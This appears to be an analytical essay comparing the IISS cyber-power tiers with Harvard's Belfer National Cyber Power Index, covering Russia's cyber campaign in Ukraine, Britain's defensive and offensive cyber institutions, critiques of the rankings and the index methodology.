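Bateman (2022) identified limited Russian cyber capacity, weak Russian institutions and the defensive efforts of Ukraine and its allies as the main constraints. The timing of the attacks supports a mixed explanation. Several early operations worked, including the one against Viasat, so the defences could be breached. Good defence also doesn't directly explain why Russia *attempted* fewer destructive attacks from the summer onwards. A shortage of capacity explains that better, but the two are connected, because every attack risks giving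 away the access and software flaws it relied on, and a competent defender makes these slower to replace.

Sherman, too, thinks there were several causes and warns against crediting Ukrainian defence alone. He also distinguishes Russia's capabilities from its performance in the war. Russian hackers still do serious damage elsewhere, for example when criminal groups attack American hospitals.

### Whether the war confirms Russia's grade

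The institute doubted that Russia had prepared for precise cyberattacks in a high-intensity war. Russia then fought such a war and used few of them, so this appears to be one of the report's best judgements.

The war in Ukraine is good evidence that Russia could not deliver surgical cyber attacks at scale alongside its army. It is weaker evidence on whether the weakness was in the tools or in the command, which the institute's scheme treats as separate categories. Russia may have had the tools but performed badly because its leaders told the operators too late or sent them after the wrong targets, which the institute's finding didn't cover. The Viasat attack also looks like a counterexample to that finding, since on the day of the invasion it disrupted a communications service that Ukraine was using.

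Ukraine was not one of the fifteen states in the study, which limits the report's use in understanding Russia's war there. The report compares each country with the others, but a war depends on a particular attacker and defender, and on whoever helps them. Readers in 2021 could have learned a good deal from it about Russia's limitations, but not about Ukraine's ability to exploit them.

Russia's grade is also harder to judge because its doctrine hardly uses the word "cyber" and refers instead to "information confrontation", which covers both attacks on networks and attempts to influence minds. One possible aim of the psychological part is to prolong an adversary's internal policy debates, according to the study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that The Republic of Agora reposted. Wipers that achieve little on the battlefield might still serve that kind of aim. But if the aim in 2022 was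 to break Ukraine's will to fight, Russia failed by its own standard as well. Dickson, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, still counts Russian cyber actors among the most aggressive and sophisticated in the world. That assessment is compatible with both a place in Tier Two and a poor performance in one war.

Willett wrote about the conflict in *Survival* that autumn. According to the summary in Routledge's *Survival 64.5* (2022), he thought the fighting had shown a good deal about how cyber war works, including the contest for public opinion and the role of "vigilantes". Volunteers took part on both sides. Ukraine's "IT Army" attacked Russian government websites, and the Russian state encourages patriotic hackers. The seven categories have no obvious place for these volunteers, who add to a country's power without being under its command.

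### Britain's defences and its dependence on others

Willett also told The Economist that the Ukrainians had probably taught the United States and the UK more about Russian cyber tactics than the reverse. That slightly weakens the case for the UK's grade, because a world-leading intelligence service ought to know Russian tactics.

IISS researchers rated British intelligence and cyber security as world-class. They were most impressed by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in October 2016 as part of GCHQ and had 740 staff. The government had previously relied mostly on market forces to make companies improve their security, but it began to intervene directly under its £1.9 billion plan for 2016–21. The NCSC worked with internet providers to block common, unsophisticated attacks before they reached the public, starting with people's dealings with government.

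The UK's share of global phishing fell by almost three-fifths over the first two years of this work. The NCSC may deserve only part of the credit, because a country's share can also fall when attacks rise elsewhere. The breaches that businesses reported in the 2020 survey cost an average of only £3,230 each. But the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found some problems in how the government was delivering the programme.

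The researchers took the UK's first place in the UN telecommunications agency's 2018 index as a sign that the system worked. They were more sceptical of a ranking of universities by their contributions to the two leading AI conferences, acknowledging in a note that it "has weaknesses", as "all rudimentary scoring systems" do. Oxford came 7th, Cambridge 22nd and University College London 30th, against 9th, 24th and 43rd for the top three Chinese universities. They also describe the ranking as a top-40 list, although it includes a university in 43rd place. Their caution about the university ranking should also apply to the UN index, which mostly measures what governments have committed to and put in place.

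The chapter counts about 6,000 AI companies in 2018, but only about 2,800 of them advertised themselves as working in AI. About 400 specialised in deep learning, the technique behind most of the field's recent progress. These figures show an active industry but not how it compares with its rivals.

The UK's shortage of skills was a clearer weakness. A government inquiry in 2020 found shortages at every level, from basic skills to specialists. The government responded with measures including an £84 million education programme. The researchers thought the diagnosis was accurate but that it was too early to judge the results. They also reported a warning from unnamed specialists that the armed forces would struggle to build deep expertise unless people could spend their whole military careers in cyber, as they can in the United States.

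Britain's weakness that would be hardest to fix was its lack of a domestic industry able to build and export the network equipment that might shape the future internet. It could only manage the risks of buying from others. The Chinese company Huawei supplied between 5% and more than 30% of the equipment in some operators' 4G networks. British officials inspected Huawei's products, including their code, at a centre in Banbury, but other foreign suppliers such as Cisco, Ericsson and Nokia faced no equivalent oversight.

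In July 2020 the British government banned purchases of Huawei equipment for new 5G networks and ordered operators to remove all existing Huawei equipment from them by 2027. The researchers concluded that Washington had forced the decision. American export controls had cut Huawei off from US chip technology, making its products less reliable, and Washington's aim seemed to be more to stop the spread of Chinese technology than to deal with an immediate threat. A state that has to reverse its own decision because an ally has changed the market can hardly lead the world in this category, and that alone would keep the UK out of Tier One, however good its intelligence and offensive capabilities are.

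### The National Cyber Force and British offence

The National Cyber Force is the part of the British system that differs most from other countries' systems. It replaced a joint programme that GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had run since 2014, and its work ranges from disrupting criminals and terrorists to preparing for war. The foreign secretary or the defence secretary authorises each operation, depending on its purpose. The researchers compared its creation to merging the offensive cyber capabilities of US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI, and knew of nothing like it elsewhere.

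Britain has a single cyber command, the National Cyber Force (NCF), whereas Russia's agencies compete with one another, and the war in Ukraine makes the British choice look sensible. A single command also helped Britain economise, since it had fewer people and less money than the United States or China. It is unknown whether this arrangement would work in a major war, and in peacetime the NCF mostly deals with non-military targets.

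The judgement that Britain is, with the United States, a world leader in cyber offence is less well supported than the judgements on its defence, because it rests mostly on official statements and the Snowden documents. Those documents suggest that GCHQ had pioneered offensive techniques since about 2000, particularly to disrupt terrorists' thinking and communication, but the government neither confirms nor denies their contents. British forces also tried out cyber operations in Afghanistan and elsewhere, but by 2021 the government had formally acknowledged only those against Islamic State.

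An operation against a terrorist group is weak evidence of how well one would work against a state with proper defences. The institute called the full offensive potential of the United States "largely undemonstrated", and the same is true of Britain's.

### Willett's connection to the British evidence

Willett had worked on much of what this chapter assesses. He held his senior cyber posts while GCHQ was building the offensive and intelligence capabilities that the researchers rated highly, and he then designed the institute's method for grading them.

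The judgement of Britain's offensive capability is less independent than it looks, because Willett, a former GCHQ insider, had a leading part in a project that relied heavily on official statements. This does not show that the grade is biased. The report was a team effort, and the chapter cites open sources and is frank about British shortcomings in skills and industry. Willett's 33 years at GCHQ also made him better placed than most to tell which leaked documents matter. A more sceptical view of Britain's offensive capability would probably not have changed its tier, since it needed only one world-leading category to reach Tier Two and its dependence on foreign equipment kept it out of Tier One.

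Independent evidence on British cyber operations is still hard to find. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, published a collection on the subject in July 2026, but the National Cyber Force (NCF) funded it.

Willett has since been more concerned with how states use cyber power than with how much they have, and his 2024 book, *Cyber Operations and Their Responsible Use*, is about that use. In the SecurityWeek interview, he admitted that Britain, the United States and similar countries had promised to act responsibly without giving much indication of what that meant, and he gave two examples to clarify it. Stuxnet spread beyond its target but could do damage only on systems that had the particular software used to run the centrifuges and met many other conditions, whereas NotPetya damaged any system it reached.

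By this standard, responsible use depends partly on capability. A state has to know its target in great detail to build a cyber weapon that harms only that target, so countries with excellent intelligence will find it easiest to use such weapons responsibly. British law also requires every operation to be necessary and proportionate. The institute thought Britain would probably have to be more open about its plans if it wanted to keep public support for such operations. Outsiders would need the same openness to check whether Britain meets its own standard.

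## How the ranking was received and criticised

Much of the early coverage focused on how the journalists' own countries had ranked. The United States ranked highest, and Breaking Defense pointed out that five of the seven second-tier states were US allies, which further improved the position of American forces. In Britain, National Technology News ran the headline *UK 'second tier' cyberpower*, referring to the UK's place behind the United States, but the article added that close links in cyber security strengthened both the UK and Israel.

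Edward Roche, who was writing a study of the cyber arms race, called the report a "feel-good document" in The Washington Times (2021) and thought Americans should not relax. He argued that cyber power is different from the ability to fight a cyber war. He thought the United States could attack well but was "alarmingly weak" in defence, because its government has no clear power to command private technology companies in a crisis, whereas companies in Russia and China follow government orders. He also wrote that the institute "is speculating" about American offensive capabilities, since nobody can know them without spying.

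Roche is right about the speculation, and the institute more or less conceded it by calling American capability "largely undemonstrated". His argument about obedience is weaker. Western companies helped defend Ukraine in 2022 although Kyiv couldn't order them to, and Russia's cyber campaign was poorly coordinated despite the state's power over its companies. Roche also wrote that the institute had warned that China could catch up within ten years, but it had forecast that American superiority would last at least ten years.

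In India, the debate was about whether the Tier Three ranking was fair. Nachiappan and Rajeev (2021), in *India as a Muddling Cyber-Power*, accepted much of the assessment. Several agencies share responsibility for Indian cyber security but coordinate badly, and the country depends on equipment imported from firms such as Nokia, Samsung and Huawei. The institute had also found strengths, including India's cyber-intelligence, diplomacy and vigilant private sector. But Nachiappan and Rajeev doubted that it had considered India's circumstances. India reported 1.16 million cyberattacks in 2020, and hackers have targeted its nuclear plants and electric grid.

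India's hostile neighbourhood is a weak argument for a higher tier, because it may explain weak defences but doesn't make them any stronger. It matters more for offence. The institute called India's offensive capability "Pakistan-focused", which may be a sensible choice for a country that borders Pakistan, even if it helps little against China. Under a method based on world-leading strengths, a country gets no credit for being good enough against one particular neighbour.

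The low rankings of Iran and North Korea surprised people who had followed the news. Emilio Iasiello, a cyber-intelligence analyst, wrote the most detailed critique of the ranking, *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*, for OODA Loop. He found Iran's place surprising given the number of attacks attributed to it. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon official, had anticipated this reaction in his foreword to the Belfer Center's first index, *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020). He wrote that many people would instinctively rate North Korea highly because it is threatening, but that it is weak in many key areas.

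### Unstated assumptions

Iasiello considered the report well researched and useful as a reference, but objected that it did not state its assumptions. Much of what outsiders know about a state's hacking comes from accusations by governments, security companies and the press. He argued that if the researchers had used such accusations, they should have said so at the start and shown which kinds of source they relied on most.

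The assumptions matter because specialists don't share a definition of cyber power. Dwyer (2022), in *Crafting a democratic and responsible cyber power?*, reports on a workshop in Estonia where the participants' ideas of it were "highly contextual". In discussing its scope, they tended to stress cyber security and the promotion of a state's values, whereas the institute emphasises industry and intelligence.

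The best reply to Iasiello is in the country chapters. The British chapter cites its sources throughout and shows where the evidence is thin, so a reader who distrusts a source can discount the judgement based on it. Publishing the weights also doesn't justify them. The Belfer team openly weighted its objectives equally, but that choice is as much a judgement as anything in the IISS report.

The objection still holds for comparisons *between* countries. Readers cannot easily tell, for example, whether the researchers put more trust in British ministers' statements about British hacking or in an American indictment of Iranian hackers. A short note in each chapter on what kinds of evidence the researchers used, and how far they trusted each, would have largely solved this problem without turning the study into an index.

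Published data also let other people test a ranking. *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?* (2020) used the Belfer variables to test a prediction from international relations theory that states with more cyber power have less reason to cooperate. Across 29 countries, neither greater capability nor demonstrated power reduced cooperation as the theory predicted. The sample is small, and the theory may be wrong rather than the measurements. To run such a test on the IISS report, a researcher would first have to turn its prose into numbers.

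### Judging power by its effects

Iasiello also doubted that the categories measure power at all. A government that has written a cyber strategy is better placed to improve its security, but hackers may breach its networks as often as before. He thought the only real way to measure cyber power at present was to add up the damage from offensive operations attributed to each state. He conceded that this shows only what is known, and that a state's total capability may be greater.

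Beecroft's criticism was similar to Iasiello's. Both wanted evidence of what states achieve, but Iasiello would count only the effects of attacks. Erickson and Rasmussen's 2025 US Army War College conference paper, *From Elements to Effects*, uses a scheme from a 2005 RAND conference report to separate a state's resources, the national processes that convert them into usable power, and the outcomes. The IISS mostly assessed resources and processes, which Iasiello would leave out in favour of outcomes. Governments ultimately care about outcomes, but these also depend on the opponent, and nobody knows them until afterwards.

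Iasiello's concession is also more damaging than he allowed. Successful spying and successful defence both go unseen, and even the attacks that become public are not a representative sample. Virpratap Vikram Singh, a research fellow at the IISS, told Naicker for *Redefining state influence in cyberspace* (2024) that Western states and their allies now report more incidents, partly because regulations have changed, and that naming the attacker is increasingly a way to build alliances. A count of attributed attacks therefore partly reflects the victims' laws and diplomacy.

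Experts criticised the 2020 edition of the Belfer index, which used attributed attacks, for giving a crude attack the same credit as a highly sophisticated one. In the 2022 edition, the Belfer Center team acknowledged the weakness but said it could not measure technical complexity from public data. The effects of attacks are probably more useful as a check on an existing judgement, as the war in Ukraine was for the institute's view of Russia.

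### Breaches in the top-ranked country

Iasiello asked why so many states and criminals keep attacking the United States if it is so dominant. Roche went further and suggested that the most advanced countries are the weakest, because they depend most on technology and because cyberweapons cost less to make than to defend against.

A country with more networks and more worth stealing will attract more attacks, so the number of breaches is a poor measure of its defences. A better measure would be the share of serious attempts that succeed, but nobody knows how many attempts there are. Superiority also deters less in cyberspace than on a battlefield. Iasiello himself pointed out that an attacker can get results without confronting its target directly, so a weaker state can steal from a stronger one without defeating it.

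A place in Tier One therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and the institute attached no general prediction to the tiers. One might expect a Tier One state to collect more intelligence and mount more demanding operations than others. This is very hard to test because the United States is the tier's only member, and any pattern might come from something else about the country, such as its wealth. Policymakers can reasonably use the tier as a summary of American strengths, but not as a risk rating.

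### Cheap attacks by weak states and criminals

A ranking of states can also miss how easy it has become to do harm. Iasiello noted that a government without skilled hackers can buy offensive tools from private companies, and that ransomware, which criminals used first, had recently disrupted oil and food supplies. Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security* summarises research from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which found that at least 40 states were conducting cyberattacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011. The IISS has assessed only 25 states in its two volumes, and some of those may not be among the 40.

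The institute could reply that the ability to do harm is only a small part of national power. A purchased tool works against whoever is vulnerable to it, but hitting a chosen target at a chosen time takes the constant intelligence collection that Austin described, which few states can keep up. This is a good reason to leave criminals out of a comparison of national power. It also makes the ranking the wrong guide for someone like a hospital manager, who may have more to fear from a ransomware gang than from most Tier Two states.

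Cybercrime is difficult to include in a ranking of states. In 2022 the Belfer Center added the theft of money to its ranking as an eighth objective, and North Korea came first on it. Several prominent ransomware groups are reportedly based in Russia, but Russia received no score because its government does not say it has this aim and the Belfer team did not count the government's ties to criminals.

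### Why the Belfer index put Japan above Israel

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published its first index of national cyber power in September 2020, nine months before the IISS report. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2020) listed the results in *Ranking National Cyber Power*. He was glad that somebody had started the conversation but thought people should argue about the criteria. The index ranked China second, Japan ninth, Australia tenth and Israel eleventh. The IISS reversed part of this order by placing Australia and Israel in Tier Two and Japan in Tier Three.

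Voo and colleagues started from seven objectives that states pursue by cyber means, such as gathering foreign intelligence or shaping international norms. They used 27 indicators of capability and 32 of intent. Because the capability indicators came in different units, they rescaled each one with the formula

(country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

so that the weakest country gets zero and the strongest gets the top mark. For each objective, they multiplied a country's capability by its intent, and then combined the seven results with equal weight.

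The ranking multiplies capability by intent, so intent has a large effect on the result. A country with a capability of 80 out of 100 and an intent of 0.3 scores 24, while one with a capability of 50 and an intent of 0.6 scores 30. Half of the intent score came from strategies, official statements and similar evidence. The other half came from attributed attacks, and a single one since 2015 earned full marks for the objective it served. A government that says little and whose attacks are never attributed therefore scores badly, however good its hackers are.

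The index's charts rank 29 countries on each objective. The three that matter here have very different profiles.

| Objective in the 2020 index | Japan | Australia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | 20th | 9th | 25th |
| Defence | 6th | 11th | 23rd |
| Information control | 12th | 9th | 4th |
| Foreign intelligence | 18th | 9th | 4th |
| Commerce | 4th | 8th | 11th |
| Offence | 16th | 14th | 6th |
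| International norms | 3rd | 7th | 17th |
| Overall | 9th | 10th | 11th |

Under equal weighting, Japan's good results in norms, commerce and defence made up for its poor results in intelligence and offence. The IISS does not average across categories, so being good but not world-leading in several of them could not lift Japan into Tier Two. Its weakness in intelligence probably also counted against it more than once, since attack and defence both depend on intelligence.

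Israel has nearly the opposite profile. It was among the leaders in intelligence, information control and offence, which is enough for Tier Two, but an average also includes its low ranks elsewhere. Some of those low ranks are hard to believe. Voo and colleagues warned that secretive states would be "vastly under-ranked" and suspected that Israel was one of them. The offence ranking is also odd, with Spain fifth, one place above Israel.

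Australia was only one place behind Japan in the index overall, and a slightly different set of indicators could have reversed their order. It ranked between 7th and 14th on every objective, so nothing in the index obviously supports calling it world-leading at anything. Its place in Tier Two may owe a good deal to the Five Eyes, whose shared intelligence is hard to measure with indicators collected country by country.

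Voo and colleagues counted a larger share of the population online as a strength in surveillance and a weakness in defence, while the IISS researchers weighed the benefits and risks of exposure together.

The 2022 edition supports the IISS on Australia, which rose to fifth while Japan fell to sixteenth. Israel also fell, to nineteenth, and remained below Japan. North Korea ranked fourteenth, above both. It benefited from the new objective of stealing money, on which only China, North Korea, Vietnam and Iran scored any points. The rest scored zero, including those that had no intention of stealing money.

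Other changes in rank also show how much the results depend on the data. Vietnam, which the IISS had put in Tier Three, climbed from twentieth to eighth because its rank for intent rose from sixteenth to third, while its capability remained steady. China ranked first for defence in 2020 and twenty-first in 2022. Its defences can hardly have weakened that much in two years, so most of that fall must come from changes in the indicators and in what was publicly known. The Belfer Center team warned readers not to treat a lower rank as an absolute decline. The 2022 edition was much closer than the 2020 edition to the IISS's view of Chinese defence.

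The Belfer ranking measures "comprehensiveness", meaning how many objectives a state pursues by cyber means and how well equipped it is for them. It is therefore useful for seeing what governments are trying to do, and the results by objective are more informative than the overall rank. The IISS approach looks better for judging how strong a secretive state is, because a researcher can allow for secrecy in a way that a formula rewarding disclosure can't.

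S&P Global (2022) described the index as biennial, but no third edition appears to have followed. Rosenbach later worked on a different comparison, the *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), which covers artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology in 25 countries. Its online dashboard lets readers try different inputs with sliders, which is a sensible way to deal with disputes over weights.

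### The second volume and the Cyber Power Matrix

The institute's second volume came out in 2023 and used the same method. It covered Brazil, Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and put none of them in Tier One. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, Germany and the Netherlands were the strongest, because of their roles in the digital economy and cyber diplomacy and their membership of NATO and the European Union. Both had gaps in intelligence and offence, but the researchers thought that partnerships with more capable states made up for them. The Belfer index had also rated both countries highly, so the two methods gave roughly similar results for them.

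The researchers did not think Turkey led the world in any category, and they mainly blamed domestic governance. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had used cyber tools for surveillance but showed no world-class strength in other areas, though both were rich enough to buy help from abroad. Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa had low ambitions because they faced few external threats. This partly answers Nachiappan and Rajeev, since the institute did use a country's circumstances to explain its level of power. Whether those circumstances should also affect the grade is a separate question, and nothing in the institute's criteria suggests that they do.

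The institute called its national assessments a "snapshot in time", but it does not appear to have put the original fifteen states into new tiers since 2021. Their tiers therefore predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the Volt Typhoon disclosures.

The IISS's next project was the Cyber Power Matrix, an online record of state activity in cyberspace since 2001. The institute released a trial version in 2024 and planned a full launch for 2025. Erickson and Rasmussen describe it as a regularly updated collection of public data on cyber operations, disinformation campaigns and the ownership of undersea cables, which users can view as a map, a timeline or a network. Unlike a printed report, it can keep up with events, but it lacks secret operations, as such collections usually do.

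The IISS may also move closer to the Belfer approach, because Julia Voo, who led the Harvard team behind the Belfer index, now runs its programme on cyber power and future conflict, according to Singapore International Cyber Week's short biography of her (*Moderator*).

### Energy, data and artificial intelligence

Erickson and Rasmussen argue that AI has exposed a gap in both the IISS and Belfer Center rankings, which gave little attention to the large amounts of data and electricity that AI systems need. The largest data centres often draw more than 100 megawatts each. Erickson and Rasmussen expect enemies to make data centres, power plants, water systems and telecoms lines higher-priority targets as armed forces come to depend on AI. They also criticise governments for planning energy and cyber power separately, and for discussing the two together mainly in relation to protecting the grid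 from hackers.

Erickson and Rasmussen's point about energy and data is a useful addition to the institute's treatment of AI. The British chapter counted AI companies and research papers, which give some idea of who can develop the technology but not of who has the electricity to run it at scale. Erickson and Rasmussen are less fair in describing the IISS approach as mainly military and intelligence-focused, because Austin gave the digital economy as the main reason for the American lead. They do not recalculate either ranking with energy and data included, so it is unclear whether any country would change places.
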